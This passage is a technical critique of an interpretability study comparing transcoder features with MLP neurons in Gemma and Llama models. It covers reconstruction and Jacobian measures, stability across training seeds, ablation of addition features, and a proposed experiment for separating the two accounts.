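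In a similar case, features track the model's position in a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. Seven of the eight clearest such features in the same layer had a neuron that responded most strongly at about the same position.

A similarity of 0.7 is a loose match, since two output vectors of length 1 with that similarity differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2 - 2 \cdot 0.7} \approx 0.77$. Even at 0.95 the difference is about 0.32. (These lengths follow from geometry and are not results from the paper.) Removing the feature is therefore a different edit from removing the neuron, and whether the difference matters depends on how the rest of the model responds to it and on the tolerance. The features also fire only about a third as often as their neurons, so there are many tokens where a neuron is moderately active and its feature is off, and where it is a mistake to call the two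 the same unit.

### Reconstruction and small edits

As reported earlier, thresholded neurons with a trained linear correction do worse than transcoders on reconstruction but better on next-token probabilities. Without the correction, they do badly on both. Their advantage on next-token probabilities is less impressive because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly on those probabilities, while the transcoders apparently had no such extra training.

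Their own transcoders give a clearer example of the measures ranking two decompositions in opposite orders. They trained two on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one from random starting weights and one whose encoder started at the neurons' directions. The second left slightly more of the variance unexplained (0.209 versus 0.195), but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's, with a divergence of 1.16 versus 1.29, where 0 is a perfect match. Choosing by reconstruction would therefore mean using the transcoder that predicts the model's output less accurately.

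Transcoders do better on the replacement score, a different measure with a similar name. It estimates how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than error terms, so Shabalin and Piotrowski group it with reconstruction. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but the TopK transcoders did not.

Transcoders also capture some narrow concepts that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the single unit that best detected each of 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security". The text that most strongly activated the chosen Gemma Scope feature contained the pair 76% of the time, while the equivalent text for neurons almost never did. But on 113 broader classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders in every model. These results concern what a unit detects, so by themselves they don't show that the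 two decompositions make conflicting predictions about the effects of interventions.

Comparing Jacobians comes closer to the criterion, since they capture the effects of very small edits. The similarity of about 0.3 mentioned earlier, between a transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's, comes almost entirely from the neuron features. The neuron features alone reached 0.3, and the remaining features reached about 0.05. In late layers, thresholded neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders.

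A similarity of 0.3 means that, for small edits in random directions, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's predictions leaves at least $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$ of the squared effect unexplained. (The percentage is derived here.) For neurons with a similarity of 0.45, the figure is about 80%. Neither dictionary predicts the effects of small random edits well. Researchers rarely make random edits, and part of the real Jacobian may be the interference that Olah described. Still, the result counts against using most non-neuron features to predict what an edit will do.

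### How much survives retraining

The earlier comparison of transcoders trained from two random seeds was one of several that Shabalin and Piotrowski ran with TopK dictionaries of different sizes. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second run, 78% of them neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, 48% of them neuron features. The number of stable features only slightly more than doubled, although the dictionary was 32 times larger.

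Many of the non-neuron features had barely changed during training. In a TopK transcoder, the typical input direction of a non-neuron feature still had a similarity of 0.48 to its random starting direction, compared with almost zero for neuron features. Starting the encoder at neuron directions raised the share of features with some resemblance to a neuron (a similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92% and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Much of the apparent disagreement between such dictionaries therefore comes from how they were initialized.

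This doesn't hold for every kind of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred across seeds but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski neither explain these features nor study them further. Their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong if it covers this case. These features are the best place to look for a real disagreement, because neither the seed nor a duplicate neuron explains them.

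### Removing the addition features

The study's most direct intervention tested arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses for addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. They found 87 in the dictionary with the strongest results, in two groups. The 63 features in the first group had output directions close to those of the addition neurons, and the 24 in the second matched less well. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output in the original model.

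| What they removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 weaker matches | no noticeable change |

In the first three rows, the two decompositions agree that addition depends on this small group of units. The edits aren't identical, so the agreement isn't about a single intervention, but it is consistent with both lists describing the same mechanism.

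Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 weaker features are artefacts of incomplete training, since removing them alone does nothing, even at four times the normal strength. The other rows don't support this. Removing the other 63 features lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, but removing all 87 lowers it by 64, so the weaker features make a large difference once the others are gone.

The 24 features may contribute even when the 63 are intact, rather than serving as dormant backups. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right answer leads by 10 logits, and that the 63 features contribute 7 to that lead and the 24 contribute 4. Removing either group leaves the right answer ahead, but removing both puts it behind. Accuracy doesn't reflect the smaller group's effect because it changes only when the answer does. Measuring the margin after removing each group alone and both together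 would show whether the effects add up or one group compensates for the other.

In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski reversed and amplified the output weights of 41 neurons that they associated with distress in a chat version of Gemma 3 27B. The share of conversations in which the model's replies showed marked frustration fell from 66% to 31%. This shows that a neuron account can guide an edit, but not that it is a better guide than a transcoder account, because they didn't use a transcoder account to predict the effect of the same change.

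### Testing the features that match no neuron

A complete list of neurons would correctly predict the effect of every edit to the layer's input, because it is the layer itself. The disagreement is about whether a few dozen strong neurons are enough, or whether many weak ones combine to do something that a single transcoder feature describes better. Neither the Jacobians nor the addition experiment settles this for the features without a matching neuron.

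When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". One of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained has features that respond most strongly only to "red". The output direction of one of these features has a similarity of 0.85 to a mixture of four neurons, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. Most of what this feature writes can therefore also be described as a combination of neurons, but the two accounts may conflict over what makes the layer write it.

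To test this, a researcher could change the layer's input to affect the feature but not the strong neurons. In a made-up example, the feature reads the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the only strong neuron reads $(1, 0)$. Adding $(0, -2)$ to the input lowers the feature's reading by 1.2 and leaves the neuron's unchanged. The transcoder account predicts that the layer writes less of "red", while the thresholded-neuron account predicts no change. If the original layer writes less of "red", the weak neurons matter and the transcoder captures something the short list of neurons misses. If the amount stays the same, the feature's input direction is at least partly an artefact.

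The Jacobian results favour the neurons for very small edits averaged over all directions, but they don't cover larger edits or the directions that separate the two decompositions. Shabalin and Piotrowski state that they tested only this first-order faithfulness, not faithfulness under interventions. The stable features in the JumpReLU transcoder would be the best candidates for a test with larger edits in those directions, since retraining has ruled out the simplest reason to dismiss them, that they are accidents of one training run.
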